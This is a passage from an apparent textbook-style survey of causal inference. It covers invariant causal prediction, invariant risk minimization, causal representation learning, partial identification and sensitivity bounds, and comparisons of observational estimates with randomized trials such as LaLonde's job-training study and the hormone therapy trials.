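X and both noise terms are normally distributed, and each noise term has variance 1. X has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and nothing else differs. An investigator who does not know the equations wants to find the direct causes of Y. She predicts Y from each possible set of the other variables, separately in each environment.

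| Predictors | First environment | Second environment | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y has variance 2 | Y has variance 5 | No |
| X | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Yes |
| Z | Slope 2/3, error variance 2/3 | Slope 5/6, error variance 5/6 | No |
| X and Z | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | Yes |

The reversed chain Z → Y → X would fit the data from either environment alone as well as the true graph does. But all three of its equations would have to change between the environments, whereas in the true graph only the equation for X changes.

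The pair X and Z is stable even though Z is an effect of Y. Z depends on Y in the same way in both environments, so it carries the same extra information about Y in each. A stable set can therefore contain variables that are not causes of Y.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, deal with this by intersecting the stable sets:

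1. Take every subset of the recorded variables, including the empty one.
2. Test whether Y has the same relation to that subset in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. Reject the subset if the test fails at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report the variables that belong to every subset not rejected.

In the example the surviving sets are {X} and {X, Z}, and the method reports X.

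With probability at least 1 − α, every variable the method reports is a direct cause. The set of true direct causes is one of the sets tested, and because its relation to Y is stable across environments, the test rejects it with probability at most α. The method reports the intersection of the accepted sets, so if this set is accepted, every reported variable is a direct cause. The guarantee depends only on the test of this one set, so the number of sets tested doesn't matter.

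The guarantee does not need faithfulness. If effects happen to cancel, additional sets may pass, which can only shrink the intersection. Too little data has the same result. In the example, about 100 cases per environment give an 80% chance of detecting that the slope on Z differs between environments. If the variance of X had risen only to 1.1, the same chance would need about 30,000 cases per environment. With fewer, {Z} would probably pass as well, and since {X} and {Z} share no variable, the method would identify no causes.

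This caution can keep invariant prediction from recovering the exact set of causes. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of linear system and compared their method with six others. Invariant prediction kept the chance of naming a false cause below 5% in every setting, while each of the other methods had an error rate of 40% or more in some. But LiNGAM, which relies on non-normal noise, was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 54 settings, while invariant prediction was best in 23.

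### When the conditions fail

The investigator must know which records come from which environment. Pooled records form a single environment in which every set, including the empty one, is trivially stable, so the method identifies no causes. She does not need to know what differed between the environments. Errors in sorting the records weaken the method but do not invalidate it, as long as they are unrelated to Y. She can also create environments by splitting one data set on something that Y does not influence, such as an event that came before it.

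Splitting the data on an effect of Y can give a wrong answer. Suppose Z is an effect of Y, and a researcher puts cases with high Z in one group and those with low Z in the other. For a given X, Y now tends to be higher in the first group, so the test rejects {X}. The relation between Y and Z is the same in both groups, so {Z} and {X, Z} pass, and the method wrongly identifies Z as a cause of Y, with no sign of the error.

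The environment must not change Y directly. If the noise in Y, rather than the variance of X, rose from 1 to 4, no set would be stable, and the investigator would learn only that an assumption was false. This condition is hard to meet outside a laboratory, since two towns that differ in rainfall probably also differ in noise levels, working hours and other things that affect sleep. If she thinks only a few environments changed Y directly, she can require stability across the rest.

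The records must include the direct causes of Y. One of them may go unrecorded only if it does not change between environments and is unrelated to the recorded direct causes. If X is unrecorded, neither the empty set nor {Z} is stable, and the method reports nothing. Hidden common causes can also lead the method to report an indirect cause. Suppose rainfall differs between two towns and affects walking, and walking affects sleep. Health, which is unrecorded and the same in both towns, affects both walking and sleep. People who walk a lot despite the rain are healthier than people who walk as much in dry weather, so sleep given walking differs between the towns. Sleep given rainfall is the same in both towns, and so is sleep given both rainfall and walking. The method therefore reports rainfall, which is only an indirect cause of sleep. Peters and colleagues prove that with hidden variables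 the method still reports only direct or indirect causes, if faithfulness holds and the environment is not an effect of the variables.

They also describe a version that finds the direct effect of X on Y even when a hidden variable H influences both. Let Y = γX + H + noise, and let X vary more in the second environment for reasons unrelated to H. For any guess g, the remainder Y − gX equals (γ − g)X + H + noise. Its distribution is the same in both environments only if g = γ, because otherwise the extra variation in X changes it. The environment acts as an instrument here, but unlike the park in the earlier example, it does not need to change the average of X.

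Finally, the environments must vary enough. If the second environment changes only the noise in Z, the distribution of Y does not change, so the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes of Y. In linear models with normal noise, it is enough for each variable other than Y to change on its own in some environment, or for a second environment to randomly rescale the noise in all of them. For some graphs, one change to one direct cause is almost always enough, even if nobody knows which variable changed.

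### Yeast genes and college degrees

Peters and colleagues tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 strains that each had a different gene deleted. They treated normal yeast as one environment and the deletion strains as the other, without specifying to the method which gene was missing from which strain. They left out the strain lacking a gene when predicting that gene's effects, then used the strain to check the prediction.

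The method selected eight pairs of genes, and six were correct, meaning that deleting the first gene pushed the activity of the second into the most extreme 1% of its normal range at either end. About 9% of randomly chosen pairs would meet this criterion. Four other methods each had one or two correct pairs among their top eight. The result is impressive but rests on eight pairs out of some nine million possible. With a looser requirement on how well the model must fit, the method selected 21 pairs, of which 9 were correct. The second environment consisted of deliberate experiments, although the method did not fully use that fact.

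Their other example uses only observational data, on 4,739 American school pupils and 13 recorded attributes, to study what makes a pupil more likely to get a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, which was settled before any of them graduated. Of the 8,192 sets of attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Two attributes had an effect in the same direction in all of those sets. Higher test scores raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Both effects are plausible, but they can't be checked against the truth, and something unrecorded, such as help from parents, may influence both test scores and degrees.

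### The cost of the search

The number of sets doubles with each additional variable, so thirteen attributes give 8,192 sets and fifty would give about 10¹⁵. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that deciding whether any non-trivial stable set exists is NP-hard, even for linear relations and two environments. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

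The problem stays hard even when the investigator knows every covariance exactly and the data identify the causes. The data can therefore determine an answer that no feasible computation would find. The gap between the levels of the causal hierarchy is different, because no amount of computing can close it.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real systems may be easier. Gu and colleagues propose a fast method that penalizes each variable according to how much the predictions shift between environments when it is included. The method recovers the direct causes if the variables have a suitably simple structure and if the predictions from any set containing a variable related to the noise in Y shift between environments. In the example, {X, Z} does not meet the second condition unless the second environment also changes the equation for Z. If the variance of the noise in Z also rose to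 4, the slopes for X and Z would move from 1/2 and 1/2 to 4/5 and 1/5.

Researchers can now test such methods on physical devices. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) describes computer-controlled devices with known causal structure, including a tunnel in which light passes through two polarizing filters before reaching sensors. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) compares methods for finding the five causes of one sensor's reading among eleven recorded variables. It reports that its exact search identified causes effectively, while FAIR, a method based on neural networks, found none, possibly because its optimization failed. In principle, FAIR should handle the nonlinear effects of the filter angles better than the exact search.

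### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction starts from a list of variables, but images do not come with one, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the stable features and the prediction rule together. Their example is a program trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It may learn to recognize landscapes and fail on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, a learner could discard the link with grass because it varies.

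Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns a function that turns each image into features and a classifier that uses those features. It minimizes the total error across environments while requiring that the same classifier be the best one for those features in every environment. The practical version replaces this constraint with a penalty, which is large if multiplying all the predictions by some factor would reduce the error in any environment.

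IRM requires only that the average of Y for given features be stable across environments, so unlike invariant causal prediction, it can handle noise in Y that changes size. But it selects the stable predictor with the smallest error. In the example, it would use both X and Z, because the error variance is 1/2 with both and 1 with X alone. Setting Z by hand would then change the prediction but not Y. The learned predictor reflects causes only if the environments also differ in how the effects of Y arise.

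Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below five, but they flipped it for a random quarter of the images, so no classifier can exceed 75% accuracy from shape alone. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error, reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%.

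*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) confirmed that IRM does much better than ordinary training on this task. But the trained model depends on settings that someone has to choose, such as the size of the penalty. Choosing them by performance on the training environments would have led to a model that did worse on the test than one that ignores the image.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that IRM can also fail with unlimited data. In their model, each image combines two kinds of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation between environmental features and the label changes. If the combination is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. If there are not, its solution relies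 on environmental features.

A small example shows why. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and each of two environmental features equals the label times some strength, plus noise of variance 1. The strengths are 1 and 2 in the first environment and 2 and 1 in the second. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has strength 3 in both environments. The sum predicts the label correctly 98% of the time, while a stable feature of strength 1 would be right 84% of the time, so IRM prefers the sum. If the strengths are −1 and −2 in a third environment, the sum is right only 2% of the time there. Training on the third environment as well would have shown that the sum is unstable. Photographs may have thousands of environmental features, and ruling out all such combinations could take thousands of suitably different sets of photographs, which nobody has.

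Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if images combine the features nonlinearly, a predictor can have a near-zero IRM penalty and match the right predictor on the training environments, yet on sufficiently different environments behave like a predictor produced by ordinary training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, then trained 45,900 networks for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) to compare nine methods on seven collections of images, tuning each method with the same effort. Carefully done ordinary training matched or beat the best published results. In a later table in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), ordinary training averages 63.3% accuracy over five of these collections and IRM averages 61.6%. These results are poor evidence against the invariance principle, because in most of the collections the environments differ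 in style, such as photographs and sketches, and no misleading cue changes strength between them as colour does in the digits. They do show that IRM brings little benefit on the kind of data people usually have.

### When the variables are not given

An investigator cannot learn the causes just from a predictor that does not use colour. To find them, she must recover the variables behind the images or texts, a task researchers call *causal representation learning*. Data from one environment are not enough to identify these variables without further assumptions.

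Suppose two hidden factors A and B, say the brightness of a lamp and the height of a camera, are independent and normal with variance 1, and each image records two different linear mixtures of them. Then U = (A + B)/√2 and V = (A − B)/√2 are also independent and normal with variance 1, and the images are mixtures of them too. Every angle of rotation gives such a pair, and even unlimited images cannot distinguish between them. If the mixing can be nonlinear, even more pairs fit the images. The same ranks that let unrestricted equations fit any two variables in both causal directions also let an investigator describe any collection of images as generated by independent factors, whatever actually produced it.

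In a second environment, A has variance 4, and U and V have a correlation of 0.6. If the investigator assumes that the true factors are independent in both environments, A and B are the only pair that could be linearly mixed to give U and V, apart from their units and order. If the factors may influence each other, A and A + B also fit, with A as a cause of A + B. To exclude that pair, she needs an environment in which the second factor is set independently of the first, as in an experiment.

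*Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies how much data and how many environments suffice in practice for linear mixtures whose environments come from unknown interventions on the hidden factors. Each additional environment narrows the possibilities but requires more data collection. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) treats mixtures of unknown form and environments that may differ in more general ways. Such theorems establish what an investigator could learn if the environments met the stated conditions, but she usually cannot check whether they do because the factors are hidden.

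The light tunnel allows such a check because its builders know the factors. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested several published methods on images the tunnel produced from known settings, and none recovered those settings. The tunnel is far simpler than the scenes in ordinary photographs, so a method that fails on its images will probably fail on photographs too.

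## Bounds and sensitivity analysis under unmeasured confounding

The walking table is consistent with an effect of +0.6, 0 or −0.2, depending on the model, but not with every effect. For example, no model that produces the table has walking lower the share of good sleepers by 50 percentage points. Even when the data do not identify an effect, they usually limit it to a range of values. Economists call the search for this range *partial identification* and the ends of the range *bounds*.

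### The range without assumptions

Half the people in the table walk, and 80% of them sleep well. If everyone walked, this half would sleep as it does now. We can't tell from the records how the other half would sleep, so the share of good sleepers among them could be anything from 0 to 1. The share in the whole population would therefore be between 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. If nobody walked, the same reasoning gives a share between 0.1 and 0.6. The effect of walking is therefore between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is its value in Model D, and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

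Without data, the effect of walking on sleep could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The records cut this range in half, to a width of 1. With a yes-or-no outcome and two options, the range always has this width unless we add further assumptions. It also always contains zero, because any observed table is compatible with walking having no effect on anyone's sleep. The data alone therefore never determine the sign of an effect.

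The economist Charles Manski derived these bounds in 1990. The statistician William Cochran had used the same idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but he gave it up because the ranges were so wide, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

### Adding assumptions one at a time

Manski's answer to the width was to add weak assumptions and see what each one buys. Two of them apply directly to the table.

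*Monotone response* says that walking never harms anyone's sleep. The average effect then cannot be negative, and the upper end does not move.

*Monotone selection* is the assumption that the people who choose to walk would, on average, sleep at least as well as the others, whether everyone walked or no one did. Under this assumption, at most 80% of the non-walkers would sleep well if they took up walking, and at least 20% of the walkers would sleep well if they did not walk.

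| Assumption | Good sleepers if all walk | Good sleepers if nobody walks | Effect of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Monotone response | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Monotone selection | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Both | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting results this way so that readers can see how much each assumption contributes to a conclusion.

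The monotone response assumption must hold for every person. Economists can sometimes justify it from theory, for instance that people do not buy more of a good because its price rose. A sleep researcher would find it harder to justify for walking, since a late walk may keep some people awake and a long one may hurt their knees. In the clinic where physicians prescribed a drug mainly to the patients it helped, assuming that the drug never harms anyone would have ruled out the true effect of −15 points, and the records would have been consistent with this false assumption.

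Judging whether monotone selection holds requires knowing why people walk. The assumption is plausible if walkers are mostly healthy people. If doctors advise bad sleepers to walk, the inequality is reversed, and the effect lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The same table therefore supports an effect of at most 0.6 or at least 0.6, depending on who takes up walking. Together, the two assumptions imply that walkers sleep at least as well as non-walkers, so the data can contradict the pair, but they cannot contradict either assumption alone in this way.

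In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper studied how much schooling raises wages, using data on white men from an American survey. They assumed that, at any given level of schooling, men with higher scores on an ability test would earn at least as much on average as men with lower scores. This assumption alone narrowed the range of possible effects very little, but combining it with monotone response and monotone selection gave fairly tight bounds.

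### Bounds from an instrument

The park in the earlier example is an instrument for walking. Suppose the full records for the town are these:

| | Walks, sleeps well | Walks, sleeps badly | Stays in, sleeps well | Stays in, sleeps badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the park | 46% | 14% | 6% | 34% |
| Far from it | 34% | 6% | 14% | 46% |

Half the town lives in each place, and averaging the rows gives back the original walking table.

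1. *If everyone walked.* Near the park, between 46% and 86% would sleep well, since 40% of people there stay in at present. Far from it, the range is 34% to 94%. If the instrument is valid, the true share is the same in both places, so it must lie in both ranges, between 46% and 86%.
2. *If nobody walked.* The ranges are 6% to 66% near the park and 14% to 54% far from it, which leaves 14% to 54%.
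3. *The effect* therefore lies between 46 − 54 = −8 and 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points.

The width has fallen from 100 points to 80. The 20-point reduction equals the share of people whose walking depends on the park, so a weak instrument narrows the bounds only slightly. If walking had the same average effect on everyone, the answer would be exactly 20 points, but nearly all of that precision comes from the assumption.

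Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found the tightest possible bounds for this problem in 1997. They sorted people into 16 types by combining four ways of responding to the park (always walk, never walk, walk only if near, walk only if far) with four ways sleep can respond to walking. The records determine certain sums of the 16 types' population shares, and the effect is the share who sleep well only if they walk minus the share who sleep well only if they stay in. A linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, finds the ends of the range. Here the ends are again −8 and 72. This range can be narrower than the overlap of the two ranges only when the records imply that the park discourages some people from walking.

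*Instrumental Variables* (2014) objects that researchers who report only the bounds for the whole population discard what they know about part of it. Suppose that in a second town, 46% of people near the park walk and sleep well and 4% stay in and sleep well, while far from the park the figures are 36% and 14%. The shares of people who walk near the park and far from it are the same as in the first town, and the bounds are again −8 and 72. But people near and far sleep equally well in the second town, so walking has no average effect on those who walk only because they live near the park. In the first town, it raises such people's chance of sleeping well by 20 points. It seems right to report both the bounds for the whole population and the effect on this group.

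Recorded covariates can tighten the range further. Levis, Bonvini and colleagues extend Balke and Pearl's bounds to use them in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*. Calculating the range separately for each age group and averaging the results, for example, never gives a wider range than the pooled records do, and often gives a narrower one. In small samples, however, estimated ranges tend to be narrower than the true ones, as Manski and Pepper (2008) point out in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*. The lower end is the highest of several estimates, which favours any that chance has pushed up, and the reverse happens at the upper end.

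### Bounds by computer

Sorting people into types also works for other graphs, but the number of types grows very quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable can respond in 4 ways to one yes-or-no cause, in 16 ways to two, and in 65,536 ways to four. If the graph also contains hidden causes that are independent of each other, their probabilities multiply, and the linear program becomes a polynomial program, which is much harder to solve.

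Autobounds, a program that Duarte and co-authors published in 2024, accepts any loop-free graph with discrete variables. It approaches the ends of the range from outside, so if it stops early, the range it returns is too wide but still valid. It also reports how much too wide the range could be. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) warns that the computation such methods need can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories, and that they may fail to converge.

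Other work gives up some information to save effort. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) presents a method that needs no full causal graph and keeps the program linear, though a full graph might give tighter ranges. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) describes a neural network by Bellot and Dhir that takes a table of data and returns a probability distribution over the answer to a causal question. The network is quick to use, but how it spreads probability within the range depends on the prior over models that its designers chose, and more data will not correct that choice.

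### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Manski's bounds allow for a hidden common cause of any strength. *Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. One version in *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses a number ε for how many times as likely the walkers are to sleep well as the non-walkers would be under the same choice. The non-walkers would then have a 0.8/ε chance of sleeping well if they walked, the walkers would have a 0.2ε chance if they stayed in, and the effect is

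0.3 + 0.4/ε − 0.1ε.

The effect is 0.6 when ε = 1 (no confounding), 0.3 when ε = 2, and zero when ε = 4.

It is hard to say whether 4 is large, because ε describes people's outcomes rather than their cause. VanderWeele and Ding's *E-value* (2017) describes the hidden cause. Suppose walking has no effect on sleep and unrecorded health produces the whole association. Let a be the proportion of walkers in good health divided by the proportion of non-walkers in good health, and let b be the probability that a healthy person sleeps well divided by the probability that an unhealthy person does.

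1. Let f be the share of walkers who are healthy. The share among non-walkers is f/a.
2. Measured against an unhealthy person's chance of sleeping well, the walkers' average chance is 1 + (b − 1)f and the non-walkers' is 1 + (b − 1)f/a. The observed risk ratio RR is the first divided by the second.
3. This ratio rises with f, and f cannot exceed 1. Setting f = 1 gives RR ≤ ab/(a + b − 1).
4. If a and b both equal w, then w²/(2w − 1) must be at least RR. Solving for w gives

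w ≥ RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

The right-hand side is the E-value. In the walking table RR is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the E-value is 4 + √12, or about 7.5. Health would be a hidden cause of this strength if all the walkers were healthy, compared with 13% of the others, and 80% of healthy people slept well, compared with 11% of the unhealthy. For a weak association with a risk ratio of 1.3, the E-value is 1.9.

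One link can be weaker than the E-value if the other is strong enough. A hidden cause with a = 16 and b = 5 would also explain the table. But the inequality in step 3 requires both a and b to be at least RR. Cornfield and co-authors found the condition on a in 1959 while arguing about smoking, and Schlesselman derived the one on b in 1978. Model C just meets the condition on b, with b = 4, and its a is infinite because health and walking coincide.

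The same inequality bounds the true effect when confounding explains only part of the association. The true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by ab/(a + b − 1). If good health were three times as common among walkers and tripled the chance of sleeping well (a = b = 3), walking would still have to at least double that chance to produce the observed ratio of 4 (4/1.8 ≈ 2.2).

### Matched pairs and measured covariates

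Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 method suits studies that match each treated person with an untreated one who has the same recorded characteristics. If the matching captured everything that mattered, either member of a pair was equally likely to be the treated one. Rosenbaum lets a hidden difference multiply or divide those odds by up to Γ, so each member's chance of being the treated one lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). For each Γ, he calculates the largest p-value that a hidden difference of that size could produce.

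Suppose 100 pairs of a walker and a non-walker are distributed as in the walking table. Only the walker sleeps well in 64 pairs, and only the non-walker does in 4. The other 32 pairs are uninformative because both people have the same sleep outcome. If walking has no effect, the good sleeper in each of the 68 informative pairs would have slept well anyway, and the chance that this person is the walker is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The result stays significant at the 5% level until Γ reaches about 6.7. With unlimited pairs in the same proportions, this threshold would be 16.

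Real studies are often much more fragile. In the textbook's example, matched data on a job-training programme, the p-value is 0.002 with no hidden difference but rises above 0.05 once Γ exceeds 1.23. That value corresponds to a hidden trait that makes one member of a pair 55% likely to be the trainee, instead of 50%. The calculation is pessimistic because it allows the hidden trait to predict earnings as strongly as possible.

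In 2020 Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed a sensitivity analysis for linear regression. They measure the strength of a hidden cause by the share of the remaining variation that it explains in the treatment and in the outcome. Their *robustness value* is the share it would have to explain in each to bring the estimate to zero. For the walking table it is 52%. It would be 11% if 52% of walkers and 40% of others slept well, a risk ratio of 1.3.

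They also showed how to compare the hidden cause with a recorded one. Their example uses a survey of refugees from Darfur to estimate how being injured in an attack affected support for peace. Injury raised support by an estimated 0.097 on an index from 0 to 1. The attacks were mostly indiscriminate within a village, but women suffered a particular kind of violence, so gender was probably the strongest recorded influence on who was hurt. A hidden cause as strong as gender would lower the estimate to 0.075, and one three times as strong would lower it to 0.030. A sceptic who thinks the true effect is 0.030 or less then has to name a hidden cause at least three times as strong as gender, which is more useful to debate than whether confounding might exist.

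### Objections to the E-value

Epidemiologists now routinely report E-values. For instance, the Global Flourishing Study calculates one for every association it reports between its two waves of interviews, according to *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*. Critics, including John Ioannidis and co-authors in 2019, have raised several objections.

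One objection is that the E-value only restates the risk ratio. *A First Course in Causal Inference* concedes this but replies that the E-value has a meaning the risk ratio lacks. That reply seems fair if researchers go on to use that meaning, but often they don't. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk*, a clinical study of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), reports an E-value of 1.73, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.2, and calls its finding "moderately robust". Whether there is likely to be a hidden cause strong enough to explain away the association depends on the causes of pre-eclampsia, which the formula does not take into account.

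There can be no general scale for "plausible" confounding, because the E-value concerns whatever confounding remains after adjustment. An E-value of 2 means something different in a study that adjusted for age, income and illness than in one that adjusted for nothing. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* asks researchers to report the E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, name specific hidden causes, and compare the E-value with the strength of recorded causes. The simplest comparison drops each recorded covariate in turn and treats it as the hidden cause. The textbook's author knows of no formal justification for this. Cinelli and Hazlett's method provides one, but only for linear regression.

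Several hidden causes can also act together. Suppose three independent traits each double the chance of the outcome, and all the treated people have all three, while each trait is present in half of the untreated. One such trait could produce a risk ratio of at most 1.33, but the three together produce 2.4. The E-value for 2.4 is 4.2, and a researcher who observed that no known trait has a strength near 4.2 would wrongly conclude that the effect was real. The theorem still covers this case, because all combinations of the traits can be treated as a single hidden cause, whose strength is 8 when people who have all three traits are compared with people who have none. But few readers will think of a combined cause when they read an E-value.

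### Deciding with a range

Whether a range is enough depends on the decision. The share of people who sleep well if nobody intervenes is known exactly from the records, at 50%. If everyone had to walk, the share would lie between 40% and 90% with no assumptions, and between 50% and 90% under monotone response. Someone who accepts monotone response, and for whom walking has no drawbacks, can recommend it without knowing where the effect lies between 0 and 0.8. But if a programme to get people walking were worth its price only for an effect above 0.1, even the narrowest range in the table, 0 to 0.6, would leave it unclear whether to fund the programme.

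When the range includes both harm and benefit, the decision needs a rule for handling ignorance as well as data. Manski proposes choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from what the best policy would have achieved. Suppose a health service has to tell each person either to walk or to stay in, and knows only that the effect of walking lies between −0.2 and 0.8. The largest possible regret is 0.2 if it tells everyone to walk and 0.8 if it tells everyone to stay in. Telling 80% to walk and 20% to stay in reduces it to 0.16, which is the regret at either end of the range. A more cautious service, concerned only with the worst outcome, would leave people alone if allowed, because telling everyone to walk could lower the rate of good outcomes from the present 50% to 40%.

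If the service picks the 80% at random, it has also run an experiment. Experimental results enter the bounding programs as additional equations, and *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) builds on this to help choose which experiments to run when passive data leave the bounds too wide.

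## How closely observational estimates match randomized experiments

Researchers can learn something about how strong hidden common causes usually are, which sensitivity analysis does not show, by comparing experiments with observational studies of the same questions. The gap between the two answers to a question indicates how far off the observational study was, provided that both studies examined the same treatment in the same kind of people.

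### A job-training programme

In the 1970s an American programme called the National Supported Work demonstration gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects. Its male participants were former addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. The evaluators randomly assigned about half of the people in their study to a control group. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used the results to test the methods economists use when they have no experiment. He kept the trained participants but replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, the PSID and the CPS.

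Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reprint LaLonde's (1986) estimates of how much job training changed men's yearly earnings in 1978. The samples included 297 trained men, 425 experimental controls, and comparison groups of 2,490 men from the PSID and 15,922 from the CPS.

| Comparison group | Raw gap | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Gap in earnings growth since 1975 | Adjusted for everything recorded |
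|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental controls | +$886 | +$798 | +$847 | +$662 |
| PSID | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | +$425 | −$1,228 |
| CPS | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | +$1,714 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly matters with the experimental controls, but with the survey groups it changes even the sign of the estimated effect. The men in the surveys earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, compared with $3,000 for the men in the experiment. LaLonde found that tests of how well each model fitted the data gave little help in choosing between the estimates.

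Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1999. They studied the 185 trained men with recorded 1974 earnings, for whom the experimental estimate of the programme's effect was $1,794. They estimated each man's *propensity score*, the probability of being in the programme given his recorded characteristics, and compared trained men only with survey men who had similar scores. Their estimates were close to $1,794.

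Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with newer methods. With the CPS as the comparison group, every adjusted estimate was positive and several were near the benchmark. With the PSID, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After they removed people who had no counterpart in the other group, the PSID estimates were all negative, while the experimental effect for the remaining men was $306. The standard errors were large enough that chance could account for this difference. In LaLonde's original male sample, which lacks 1974 earnings, most of the modern estimates were also negative. The well-known success therefore depended on a particular subset of men and a particular survey.

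A researcher without the experiment could have had some warning from a *placebo test*, which estimates a treatment's effect on something it cannot have affected. The training took place after 1975, so it cannot have affected 1975 earnings. Yet every method that used a survey group estimated a large negative effect on them, even after the trimming. The test is harsher than the main analysis because it cannot adjust for 1975 earnings, as the main analysis does, but it suggests that the trained men differed from the others in ways that the remaining variables did not capture.

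Even where the average estimate was accurate, the estimates for men with different characteristics were not. In the CPS comparison, these ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, against −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment. Imbens and Xu suspect that the accurate averages gave researchers a false sense of confidence.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

LaLonde's survey groups differed visibly from the trained men, but an observational estimate can also be wrong because of when the study starts counting events. The Nurses' Health Study, which followed a large group of American nurses, reported in 2000 that women taking hormones after menopause had about 40% fewer major coronary events than women who had never taken them. The Women's Health Initiative gave 16,608 women either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. It stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, and reported a 29% higher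 rate of coronary heart disease in the hormone group.

Much of the gap between the observational and randomized results seems to arise because the observational studies started with women who were already taking hormones. According to *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference*, hormones raised the risk of a heart attack in the first years of use, after which the risk relative to non-users fell. Most of the women already taking hormones were past those first years when the studies began. A hidden common cause is also a natural suspect, since women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off, but it doesn't seem to be the source of much of the gap.

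An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose that among 1,000 women who don't take hormones, 10 have a first heart attack in each of ten years. Among 1,000 women who start hormones, 50 have one in the first year and another 50 have one over the next nine, so both groups have 100 in total. Suppose a study enrols women one year after the hormone users started and, as is usual, excludes anyone who has already had a heart attack. That leaves 50 cases among 950 users and 90 among 990 non-users, so hormones appear to cut the risk by 42% even though no hidden common cause is involved.

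In 2008 Miguel Hernán and co-authors reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a series of trials. At each round of questionnaires they compared women who had just started hormones with eligible women who had not, and followed both groups from that point. Starters had 1.42 times the rate of coronary disease in the first two years (95% interval 0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 times the rate over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). According to *Probing the Pre-diagnostic Phase of Parkinson's Disease in Population-Based Studies*, differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the disagreement with the trial. The data were the same as before, so the change in the estimates came from the design. However, the intervals are wide, and Hernán's group already knew what the trial had found.

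Splitting a cohort into many small trials and pooling them also helps when a single trial would include too few people or events. In the Swedish study *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, the first month of records contained only 331 women who started treatment and 8 cardiovascular events, so the researchers emulated one trial for each of 138 months and pooled them.

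### Emulating drug trials

In *target trial emulation*, the researcher writes the protocol of the trial she would like to run, including who is eligible, which treatments she compares, when follow-up begins and what counts as an outcome. She then applies the protocol to existing records and adjusts for the recorded common causes of treatment and outcome.

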